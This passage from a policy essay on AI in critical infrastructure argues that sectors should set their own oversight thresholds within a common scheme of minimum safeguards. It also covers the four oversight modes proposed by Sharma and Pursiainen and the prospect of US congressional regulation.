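Another objection is that one scheme can't suit payments, pumps and aircraft. The matrix needs money thresholds for banks, and two-person approval is too slow for keeping aircraft apart. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four modes of oversight for AI in physical machines and matches them to infrastructure sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. It also warns that such systems struggle with cascading failures outside their training assumptions, so a mode that works on ordinary days may be too permissive in a crisis.

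Sectors should therefore set their own thresholds and time limits, but a common scheme is still useful for defining terms and setting minimum safeguards. One supplier may sell the same agent to a hospital, a waterworks and a grid company. An incident report from one is of little use to the others if "supervised" means two approvals at the hospital and a log nobody reads at the waterworks.

The US Congress could write such minimum safeguards into law. MITRE published its principles in 2023 to help set priorities in case Congress decided to regulate AI in infrastructure. Keith's report leaves the question of safeguards to the next one. Until Congress acts, a US operator outside the regulated sectors can adopt the tiers, change them or ignore them, and may have to explain its choice only after an accident.
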